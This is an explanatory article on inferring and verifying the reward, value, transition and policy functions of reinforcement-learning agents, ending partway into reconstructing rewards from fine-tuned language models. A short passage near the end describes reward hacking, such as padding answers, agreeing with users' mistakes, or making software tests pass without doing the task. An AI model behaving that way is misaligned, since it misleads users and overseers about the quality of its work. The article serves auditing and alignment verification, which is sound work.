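# Inferring and verifying the reward, value, transitions and policy of a reinforcement-learning agent

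## The parts of a learned agent, and what it means to infer or verify them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. At each step, the agent observes its situation and acts, then receives a number, the reward, and faces a new situation. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and poker at an expert level, to control robots, and to shape chatbots' answers. Four functions describe the agent and its task. The reward function scores each step, the transition function describes how the situation changes after each action, the value function estimates future reward, and the policy determines which action the agent takes.

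In a textbook problem, the reward, value, transition and policy functions can all be written on half a page. In an agent built from a large neural network, some of them may exist only as patterns spread over millions of parameters, and others may not be in the agent at all. People who need to know what the agent pursues, or whether it will stay within limits, have to estimate these functions from evidence or check them against a stated requirement.

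### Four functions in a corridor

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, not on the world, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A single photograph of a ball in flight would not be enough, because it leaves out the ball's speed.

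As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, in the order A, B, G. Each move takes it one cell left or right, except that a left move from A hits the wall and leaves it at A. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, G. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each reward multiplied by γ for each further step of delay. Moving right twice from A gives rewards of 0 and then 1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the agent bumps into the wall first, it gets the 1 a step later, and the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The shorter route is better here only because of the discount, since with γ = 1 every route that reached G would have a return of 1.

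The value of a state is the expected return from that state, and the Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy as well as on the corridor. If the agent flips a fair coin at every step, B is worth about 0.79 and A about 0.65. If it always moves left, both are worth nothing. The optimal values, V(s) and Q(s, a) from here on, are the largest that any policy achieves. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

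V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], where the sum is over all next states s′.

The terminal state G has value 0 because no reward comes after it. Moving right from B gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Moving left from B gives 0.9 × V(A), which is at most 0.9 because no return in this corridor can exceed 1, so V(B) = 1. Moving right from A gives 0 + 0.9 × V(B) = 0.9. Moving left from A gives 0.9 × V(A), which is less than V(A), so moving right must be the better action and V(A) = 0.9. It follows that Q(A, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

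| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | A | 0 | 0.81 |
| A | right | B | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | left | A | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | right | G | 1 | 1 |

Moving into a wall still has a value as high as 0.81 because the value is calculated as if the agent acts perfectly from the next step on, so the mistake delays it by only one step. Only the gap between 0.81 and 0.9 matters for choosing an action.

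Exact solutions like this one need accurate knowledge of the transitions and rewards, enough computing power, and states with the Markov property. Sutton and Barto point out that backgammon meets the first and last conditions but has about 10²⁰ states, so solving the equation would have taken thousands of years on the computers of their day. Agents therefore approximate the solution, more accurately in some states than in others. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, yet it may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all possible positions. Those positions never arise against experts, so watching expert games could not have revealed the weaknesses.

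### Where each function resides

Few trained agents contain all four functions in explicit form. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) lists what popular methods learn. Q-learning, for example, learns only Q-values, and its implicit policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. In the corridor, an agent can act on the four Q-values in the table without knowing where a move leads. But an agent that stores only the state values, V(A) = 0.9 and V(B) = 1, also has to know that moving right from A leads to B.

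REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, learns only a policy. Actor-critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). The critic makes the training signal less noisy, and the trained policy can act without the critic. Model-based methods learn the transitions and rewards, then use them to compute a policy or search through possible futures. A planning agent may well have both a transition model and a value function, because a search that stops after a few moves needs to estimate the value of the positions where it stops.

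Some language models are at the end of this range with the fewest parts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic, a network typically as large as the policy. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them, and rates each answer relative to the others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that doing without a value function saves memory and avoids the unsettled question of how best to learn one from a language model. An auditor who receives a model trained this way can examine its policy but has no value or transition outputs to read.

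The reward is usually part of the training set-up rather than the agent. Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens physically inside a robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy instead draws an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its state with an internal goal. In the usual case, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, and the trained network need not contain a copy of it.

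"The agent's reward" can therefore mean the function that the trainers used or a function that the agent acts as if it pursues, and the two can differ. Suppose training in the corridor has only strengthened the agent's tendency to move right. The agent then collects all the available reward, although nothing in it need represent G or that reward. If the goal were moved to the left end, the same agent would walk away from it.

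A network that outputs only actions may still compute something like a value, or a prediction of the next state, in its intermediate layers, because doing so helps it choose actions. Whether a given network does this is an empirical question.

### Inference and verification

Inference means estimating a hidden function from evidence. For example, an observer sees the agent move right from A and from B, and infers that reaching G is rewarded. The estimate can be wrong, and further observation may not settle it, because other reward functions would produce the same moves.

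Verification checks a stated property, such as "From A, the agent reaches G within two moves", and returns a yes, a no or a probability. Given the policy and the transition table, two look-ups are enough to check this property. If the floor is slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the agent where it was, the agent reaches G within two moves with probability only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and within five moves with probability 0.993. The policy is the same in both corridors, so a guarantee about outcomes always depends on the transitions as well as the policy. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real agent may not meet the guarantee.

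Testing can count as verification when it comes with a known guarantee. If 300 independent trial runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs only about one time in twenty. A handful of successful demonstrations gives no comparable bound. The guarantee from testing also assumes that the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

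### Explanation and assurance

People may want an explanation or an assurance from the result. An explanation answers a question such as "why did the agent move right at A?" In the corridor, the answer is that 0.9 exceeds 0.81, which doesn't establish what the agent does at B. An assurance is a claim that something will not happen under stated assumptions. Someone can get one by checking every state, without learning why the agent prefers one action to another.

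People often hope that explanation will supply some of the assurance they cannot get directly. One reason, according to Bekkemoen (2023) in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, is that auditing all possible situations is infeasible. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that engineers can inspect an intelligible policy before they deploy it. They distinguish interpretability, a property of the model itself, from explainability, which uses an outside procedure or proxy to explain a model that remains opaque. They also warn that a model's type does not guarantee that it is easy to understand. A person can trace a small decision tree by hand, but not a very deep one, while a network with only a few hidden nodes may be easy to follow.

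A common technique trains a simple proxy, such as a decision tree, to imitate a neural policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that the resulting explanation is of the proxy, not the original policy. Fidelity measures how closely the two match. If the operator deploys the tree, a proof about it applies directly to the working agent, but if the operator deploys the network, the proof covers it only where the two provably agree. Milani and colleagues are also wary of systems that learn to produce plausible reasons from examples written by people, because such reasons can raise trust without being grounded in how the agent decides.

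Sequential decisions are harder to explain than image classifications in one respect, because the reason for a move may lie in later steps. Feature attribution, which marks the inputs that most influenced an output, can show which sensor readings drove a move. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, observe that it does not show how the move serves a longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Moving right at A earns no reward by itself, so an explanation limited to the agent's current cell leaves out the reason for the move.

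### Levels of access

What anyone can infer or verify depends on what they can get at.

An investigator working from recorded behaviour has a log of states and actions but cannot choose what it contains. If every episode starts at B and the agent moves right, the log contains nothing about A. The TD-Gammon problem is the same on a larger scale.

With free querying, the investigator chooses the situations, for example by placing the agent at A or sending a language model any prompt. Some interfaces return only the chosen action. Others return the probabilities of all actions, which is considerably more informative because it distinguishes an agent that moves right with probability 0.51 from one that does so with probability 0.99. Most logs would record the same entry for both when they move right.

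An investigator with access to internal activations can read the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. These numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, so the investigator can train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that quantity, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, the investigator can intervene by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

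*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) makes a similar distinction between model-agnostic methods, which treat the agent as a black box, and model-specific methods, which work only for a particular type of policy. A proof about outcomes also requires facts about the environment, as well as access to the agent. In the corridor example, inspecting the agent would not have established that the floor was slippery.

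### How the surveys divide the field

Most work on explaining such agents is called explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, says researchers have not agreed on how to categorize this work. Some early surveys used the categories of general explainable AI, which distinguish local explanations of one action from global explanations of a whole policy, and models that are readable by design from explanations added after training. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that these categories ignore what is specific to reinforcement learning, such as the reward.

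Milani and colleagues sort methods by whether they explain the features behind a single action, the training experiences and MDP components behind the behaviour, or the agent's long-run behaviour. Qing and colleagues find that these groups overlap, since a policy written as a readable program fits both the first and the last. They instead sort methods by agent model, reward, state and task. Saulières first sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and Bekkemoen links methods to the questions users ask. Glanois and colleagues come closest to dividing the agent into reward, value, transitions and policy. They separate its inputs, its transition and reward models, and its decision-making, which includes both policies and value functions.

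Sorting claims by function clarifies which function each claim has to describe correctly, but the functions are not independent. Anyone who knows the optimal Q-values and the transitions can recover the reward by subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from the Q-value. For a left move at A, the reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. However, investigators seldom know the optimal Q-values.

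The ten cases below take the functions in turn. The first three cover which reward functions fit an agent's observed behaviour, how to reconstruct the reward behind a fine-tuned language model, and how to inspect learned reward functions in gridworlds and control tasks. The next two concern value, one in controllers for video streaming and network traffic, the other inside neural networks that play Pong, steer robots or produce text. The three on transitions cover recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices, examining the plan inside an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and using transition models to explain and test agents for strategy games. The last two concern policy, and cover the conversion of a Pong policy into a decision tree and proofs about policies that manage hospital platelet stocks and navigate robots.

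## Which rewards fit an agent's behaviour: a corridor and a short alignment test

An observer can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to test a guess such as "the agent is after something at G". Given the agent's policy and the transition function, the observer calculates which reward functions would make the policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to learn skills from experts and to find out which reward a natural system, such as an animal, optimises. Researchers have since applied IRL to artificial agents, including language models.

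Ng and Russell also described the main difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same behaviour. They called this degeneracy. The corridor is small enough that we can write down the whole set.

### The rewards that make "always right" optimal

Ng and Russell attach rewards to states rather than to moves. Let r_A, r_B and r_G be the rewards that the agent collects for each step it spends in A, B and G, where G pays once and then the episode ends. Their theorem, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains for a general audience, covers a policy that always takes the same action a₁. The policy is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

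(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. R is the list of state rewards, P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the policy, so the condition is that a₁ leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action leads to.

If the agent always moves right, V(G) = r_G, V(B) = r_B + 0.9r_G and V(A) = r_A + 0.9r_B + 0.81r_G. Moving right is optimal at A if V(B) ≥ V(A), and at B if V(G) ≥ V(A). In terms of the rewards:

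- at A, 0.1r_B + 0.09r_G ≥ r_A
- at B, 0.19r_G ≥ r_A + 0.9r_B

A reward of 1 at G and 0 elsewhere satisfies both inequalities. So does a reward of −1 in every cell, under which the agent hurries to G only because the episode ends there. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies them, since it makes every policy optimal. The behaviour does rule out some rewards, such as 0.3 at B and 1 at G. The inequality at B then fails (0.19 is less than 0.27), because the agent would do better to move back and forth between A and B, collecting the 0.3 repeatedly.

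Ng and Russell suggested two heuristics for picking one reward from the set, and both can be applied using linear programming. The observer prefers rewards that make the best action clearly better than the next best, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. In the corridor, with each reward limited to between −1 and 1, a small penalty selects −1 at A, −1 at B and 1 at G. As the penalty grows, the reward at G falls to zero, then the reward at B, leaving the explanation that the agent dislikes A. If the agent kept receiving G's reward at every step after arrival, the same procedure would keep the reward at G and set the others to zero. The heuristics find a simple reward that fits the behaviour, but the observer can't tell from them whether that reward produced it.

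### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a family of changes to the reward that always preserve the optimal policies. Choose any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state, with 0 for terminal states. Then replace the reward for a move from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. In the original corridor, where entering G gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0, we can set the potentials to 0 at A, 0.5 at B and 0 at G.

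| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left (stays at A) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A, right to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, left to A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| B, right to G | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Shaping doesn't change the best actions. It lowers each Q-value by the potential of the agent's current state, which is the same for both actions, so moving right still has the higher Q-value, by 0.09 at A and 0.19 at B. But someone who read only the shaped rewards would conclude that the agent cares almost as much about reaching B as about reaching G.

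The subtraction is essential because it stops the agent from gaining by going round in circles. A trip from A to B and back earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If a designer gave a bonus of 0.45 for entering B and subtracted nothing for leaving it, shuttling between A and B forever would be worth about 2.37 from A, against 1.35 for going straight to G.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from positive linear transformations such as doubling every reward, potential shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. More changes are undetectable to an observer who knows the MDP, because many others happen to be harmless in that MDP.

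### What each kind of data can determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how large these families are. They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. Two reward functions belong to the same group if the source returns the same data for both, and these groups form the source's invariance partition. Partial identifiability means that even unlimited data can identify only the group containing the true reward function, not which member of the group it is.

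Each use of a reward function also has an invariance partition. For planning in the corridor, for example, two reward functions are in the same group if they have the same optimal policies there. The ambiguity in the data is harmless when every group from the data source fits inside a single group for the intended use.

Their reward functions can depend on where a move ends as well as where it starts, which allows a second family of changes that they call S′-redistribution. It alters the rewards for particular next states but keeps the average for each state and action the same. On the slippery floor, where a move right from B succeeds with probability 0.8, a reward of 1 for reaching G and 0 for slipping averages 0.8. A reward of 0.5 for reaching G and 2 for slipping has the same average, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Every Q-value is therefore the same, even though the second reward function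 gives four times as much for slipping as for reaching G.

How much an observer can learn also depends on how the agent chooses. A Boltzmann-rational agent usually takes the best action, and makes mistakes less often when they would lose more reward. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β sets how reliably it picks the best action. With β = 10, it moves right with probability 0.71 at A and 0.87 at B, because the gap between the Q-values is larger at B. A maximum-causal-entropy agent, another common model, maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues.

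| What the observer sees | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Q-values | S′-redistribution |
| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectories | Rewards for impossible moves only |
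| Noisy comparisons between complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Error-free comparisons between pieces of trajectories | At least the scale of the reward and the rewards for impossible moves, and more in some MDPs |

A perfect agent's choices show only which action is best, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's error rates also show by how much. The same is true of comparisons. If a person judges two trajectories many times and sometimes prefers the worse one, the frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. A person who never errs supplies only a ranking, which may not determine whether a gamble between a good and a bad outcome is better than a certain outcome in the middle. The advantage of noisy choices depends on unlimited data and on mistakes that follow the assumed formula exactly.

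Recorded trajectories constrain the reward less than a full policy does. When every episode of an optimal agent starts at B, the reward at A can be almost anything, as long as moving left from B does not become attractive. A large reward at A therefore needs a matching penalty on the way to it.

Most of this ambiguity does no harm to someone who only wants to plan in the same environment. In the corridor, a planner moves right under every reward that fits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the ambiguity is similarly harmless for all three standard models of behaviour: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy. Skalse and colleagues point out an exception for error-free comparisons, which can be too coarse for environments that involve chance.

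### When the dynamics change

An inferred reward can be wrong in a different environment even if it is correct for every move possible in the original one. In the corridor, no move right from A lands on G, so an observer could assign −100 or +100 to the jump from A to G, and no behaviour there would contradict either number.

Now suppose someone installs a moving walkway that carries the agent from A directly to G. Under the true reward, taking it gives a reward of 1. An agent that plans with −100 for the jump will stay at A and bump into the wall forever. The outcome depends on how the learning algorithm filled in the reward for the jump, about which it had no evidence. An algorithm that assumed entering G gives a reward of 1 from anywhere would have got it right, but only because of that assumption.

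Small changes can cause the same failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever two environments have different transition probabilities, a reward function can fit perfectly in one and have any chosen average value in the other. Suppose the chance of slipping at B rises from 0.2 to 0.21. A reward of 216.8 for arriving at G and −863.2 for slipping averages 0.8 at the old probability, as the true reward does. At the new probability it averages −10, so the agent would avoid G.

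Few learning algorithms would infer these strange numbers instead of a plain reward of 1. The theorem rules out a guarantee of transfer, but it doesn't show that a typical inferred reward transfers badly. It also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If an observer can safely assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution disappears, although potential shaping remains.

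### When the model of behaviour is wrong

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. In practice the observer has to assume this, and for people the assumption is always partly false. Skalse and Abate note that IRL normally assumes exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while behavioural research finds that people discount hyperbolically and often care about risk. Misspecification is the difference between the assumed model of behaviour and how the agent actually behaves.

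Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of these gaps IRL can tolerate, but their method classified two reward functions only as equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this classification with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A model of behaviour is robust to an error if the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one.

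Their starkest results concern the discount factor. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong γ, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. To see why in the corridor, suppose the agent discounts with 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. The observer can add potential shaping of any size without spoiling the fit, because shaping that uses 0.9 doesn't change the behaviour predicted by a model that uses 0.9. Take potentials of 1,000 at A and B and 0 at G. At the agent's real discount factor, this shaping no longer cancels out, and leaves an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every move that ends in A or B. A planner who uses this reward with the correct γ will stay in the corridor forever, because the extra rewards add up to a discounted total of about 91, while entering G earns about 1.

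Slightly wrong transition probabilities have the same effect, for the reason shown in the slippery-floor example. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. Consider two Boltzmann-rational agents with β = 10, one of which receives 0.001 for entering G and the other −0.001. Despite their opposite rewards, at B they move right with probabilities of about 0.5005 and 0.4975, so an observer would need roughly 100,000 moves to tell them apart reliably. Requiring larger rewards doesn't remove the problem, since an agent's large rewards can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with very little reward left once the shaping is removed.

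An error in β, however, is harmless. Doubling β has the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational agent as doubling every reward, which does not change the ranking of policies.

Skalse and Abate regard the results as a serious challenge to using IRL to infer what people want. But they define robustness by the worst case, so a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to violate it. They acknowledge that a smaller set of candidate rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided it still contains the true reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of human behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. A trained agent is a somewhat easier case because the engineers usually know the discount factor and simulator they used, although the finished network may not act as if it had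 that discount factor.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Changing the environment can also help an observer tell rewards apart. The original and shaped rewards in the corridor are indistinguishable when γ is 0.9. If the same agent also acts with γ = 0.8, moving right at B is worth 0.36 more than the other action under the original reward and 0.32 more under the shaped one. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 would then move right at B with probability 0.973 under the original reward and 0.961 under the shaped one, so an observer with enough data could tell which reward the agent has.

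Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments resolve the ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives conditions under which two experts who share a reward but face different transitions are enough to determine that reward, up to an added constant. A single expert who adapts to a changing environment would also be enough. Engineers who train robots already vary friction and object masses, so such data need not be unusual.

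The environments have to differ in the right way, though. Rolland and colleagues show that the method can fail when the state contains exogenous variables, which the agent's actions don't affect. If an agent enjoys sunshine but cannot change the weather, its choices may never reveal that preference. The observer also has to know each environment's transitions, and the agent's reward must stay the same across environments.

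### From a set of rewards to a short test

The person in charge of an agent often needs to know only whether it will serve their own goal, not what its reward is. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a testing problem and compares the result to a driving test that one person could give to any robot. It calls a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward in every state, and ε-aligned if its value under that reward is never more than ε below the best possible.

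In the corridor, let the robot's reward be c for every move plus g for reaching the goal. If the robot always moves right, the values are V(B) = c + g and V(A) = c + 0.9(c + g) = 1.9c + 0.9g. A move left from either cell leads to A, so it is worth c + 0.9V(A) = 2.71c + 0.81g. Moving right is at least as good if:

- at A, 1.9c + 0.9g ≥ 2.71c + 0.81g, which simplifies to 0.09g ≥ 0.81c
- at B, c + g ≥ 2.71c + 0.81g, which simplifies to 0.19g ≥ 1.71c

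Both conditions reduce to g ≥ 9c, so a tester needs only one check. The 9 arises because a robot that wanders forever collects c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, while a robot at B that enters G collects c + g. A robot with c = 0 and g = 1 passes, and so does one with c = −1 and g = 0. A robot with c = 1 and g = 5 fails because it collects more by wandering forever than by entering G.

If g is exactly 9c, which includes the case where both are zero, moving left is as good as moving right, and a rational robot might do either. Behaviour that fits the reward therefore isn't enough. Brown and colleagues require the strict inequality g > 9c, so that every policy the robot might consider optimal is also optimal for the human.

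Larger problems work the same way. Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the colour of a grid cell. For each state, the tester compares an action that is optimal for the human with one that is not, and computes the difference in the discounted features they lead to. In the corridor, where the features are moves and goal arrivals, this difference is (−0.81, 0.09) at A and (−1.71, 0.19) at B. Multiplying each of the robot's weights by the matching number in the difference and adding the results must give a positive total. The weights that satisfy one such condition form a half-space, which is one half of the space of possible weights. Any robot whose weights lie in all the half-spaces is aligned, but the proof doesn't show that every aligned robot will pass.

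Most of the conditions are usually redundant. To check a condition, the tester removes it and uses linear programming to see whether it can be violated while the remaining conditions hold. If it can't, the tester drops it. In the corridor, the differences at A and B point in the same direction, so the tester needs only one of them.

### What the tester can ask

A tester with access to the robot's weights needs a single query. If the robot reports only its reward in particular states, the tester can query as many states as there are features and solve the resulting linear equations for the weights. Q-values or state values also suffice, because the tester can compute the reward from them. If the robot can only say which of two trajectories it prefers, each answer restricts the weights to a half-space. In the corridor, one such question is enough. The tester asks whether, from B, the robot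 prefers to enter G at once or to go back to A first. The returns are c + g and 2.71c + 0.81g, so the tester learns from the answer whether g exceeds 9c.

These tests are exact, but they all assume that the robot is rational, meaning it acts optimally for the reward it reports. Brown and colleagues prove that without that assumption, no finite number of queries is enough for certainty if the tester can only watch actions. A robot that occasionally moves left may move right every time the tester looks. If the robot discloses its action probabilities, a tester can check every state of a small MDP, but this quickly becomes impractical as the MDP grows.

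For black-box robots, Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing states in which to ask for an action:

- Critical states are those where the best action beats the average action by more than a chosen threshold. The margins in the corridor are 0.045 at A and 0.095 at B, so a threshold of 0.05 selects only B, and a threshold of 0.2 selects nothing.
- A machine-teaching algorithm called SCOT looks for a few trajectories that would teach the human's reward to a learner, and the tester asks for an action at each state along them.
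- The half-space heuristic asks only in the states that gave rise to the non-redundant conditions.

In one gridworld, the robot has to reach a green cell with a reward of 50 by crossing white cells with a reward of −1 each, without entering water, which has a reward of −50. Two preference questions were enough for an exact test. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the green cell to crossing more white cells, and the other that it preferred white cells to water. The half-space heuristic also needed only two states, while SCOT and the critical-state method included several redundant questions.

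Brown and colleagues then generated random gridworlds of different sizes, along with 50 misaligned agents. The exact tests caught all of them. SCOT was almost perfectly accurate but occasionally passed a misaligned agent. The half-space heuristic used fewer questions than SCOT but passed misaligned agents more often. The critical-state method scaled worst, because its tests grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complicated.

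They also prove that a tester who can build environments at will can use two of them to verify that a robot is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. The tester rescales the human's reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the robot can stay put or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose a state scores 0.6 for the human, γ is 0.9 and the tester will accept an ε of 1. For that state, the tester sets α to 0.55 in one environment, where an aligned robot should stay, and to 0.65 in the other, where it should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in every state of both environments must score each state within 0.05 of the human's score, which guarantees that it is ε-aligned in all such environments.

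Two environments are enough for any number of states, whereas the best known method for recovering the reward itself needs more queries as the number of states grows. But each query is large, because the robot has to reveal a complete policy. The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so the problem of the impossible jump does not arise.

### When the human's reward is implicit or a feature is missing

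All these tests start from a reward that the human can write down. Most people can't write one for a task like driving, but they can say which of two drives they prefer. Brown and colleagues collected such preferences in a driving simulator, estimated the person's reward from them, and made a test from the most useful questions. They left out any question where the estimated difference in value was below ε, because an acceptable robot might answer it differently from the person.

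With a simulated human, the best tests reached 100% accuracy. One of them used only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered, and going beyond 50 answers brought little improvement. The researchers counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on a pool of more than 1,000 similar questions, so the experiment shows that six questions can replace a long questionnaire but doesn't measure how a car would drive.

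In a pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the test was at most 72% accurate on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because the researchers called a reward aligned if one optimal drive looked reasonable. They concede that this ignores states a sensible driver rarely reaches. People also often compare two bad drives. A robot can rank bad options differently from the human and still always choose the best one, so a test that includes such questions may fail a robot that would behave perfectly well.

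Missing features are more dangerous because they can let an unsafe robot pass. Suppose the robot in the corridor has c = 0 and g = 1, as the tester hopes, but also gets a reward of 0.1 each time it bumps into the wall. At B it moves right, since G is worth 1 and going back to the wall is worth 0.9, and it answers the preference question about B correctly. At A, however, bumping forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, against 0.9 for heading to G, so the robot never leaves. The conditions at A and B coincided only because the tester had assumed that nothing except moves and the goal affected the reward.

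Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their biggest assumption is that the robot and tester share the same features and that rewards are linear in them. They argue that these features can be very complex, even learned by a neural network, and that robots can sometimes detect when human input doesn't fit their existing features and ask for new ones. In the corridor, though, the tester can't tell from the robot's answers that a feature is missing.

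Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give a more realistic case. In a set of driving demonstrations, the driver always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs, but no dog appears alone. The data fit a reward for stopping when the car meets pedestrians only, pedestrians with dogs, pedestrians or dogs, or any object, including a plastic bag. A car that learned the wrong reward might drive into a stray dog. Mahmud and colleagues found that extra demonstrations or preferences between trajectories did not reliably improve the learned reward. They also object that value alignment verification can detect a misaligned reward but not repair it.

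In their alternative, the agent reports its reward in a chosen state and how much each feature contributed. In the dog example, a low weight on "dogs" would expose the gap even though no stray dog appears in the data. If the person rejects the explanation, the agent offers explanations from other rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the person picks the closest. The agent updates its estimate and repeats the process until the person approves. The person still has to ask about the right states and recognise a wrong weight.

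## Reconstructing the reward behind a fine-tuned language model

Nobody can write down a short list of features that make a language model's answer good, so the tests above don't carry over easily. But an investigator often has a copy of the model from before it was trained on the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a starting model, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. The difference between the starting model and the tuned model is evidence about those scores.

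*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews work that connects IRL with language models. Much of this work builds reward models from human data so that developers can train language models with them. An auditor instead starts with a language model that has already been trained and wants to know what its reward model rewarded, though that reward model may be unavailable.

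One reason to reconstruct the reward is to detect reward hacking. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting the errors, for example by padding its answers, agreeing with a user's mistake, or making software tests pass without doing the task. An auditor who could read the reward might find those errors directly instead of guessing at them from the outputs.

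### From two models to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective in RLHF. For a prompt x and an answer y, training looks for the model π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. β is the weight of the penalty on that divergence. The penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer or drifting into text that the reward model can't score accurately.

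Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives each with probability 0.5. The reward is 1.39 for the first answer and 0 for the second, and β is 1. A model that doesn't change has an expected reward of 0.69 and no penalty. A model that always gives the first answer has a reward of 1.39 but a penalty of 0.69, so it does no better. The best compromise is to give the first answer with probability 0.8, which has an expected reward of 1.11 and a penalty of 0.19, for a net of 0.92.

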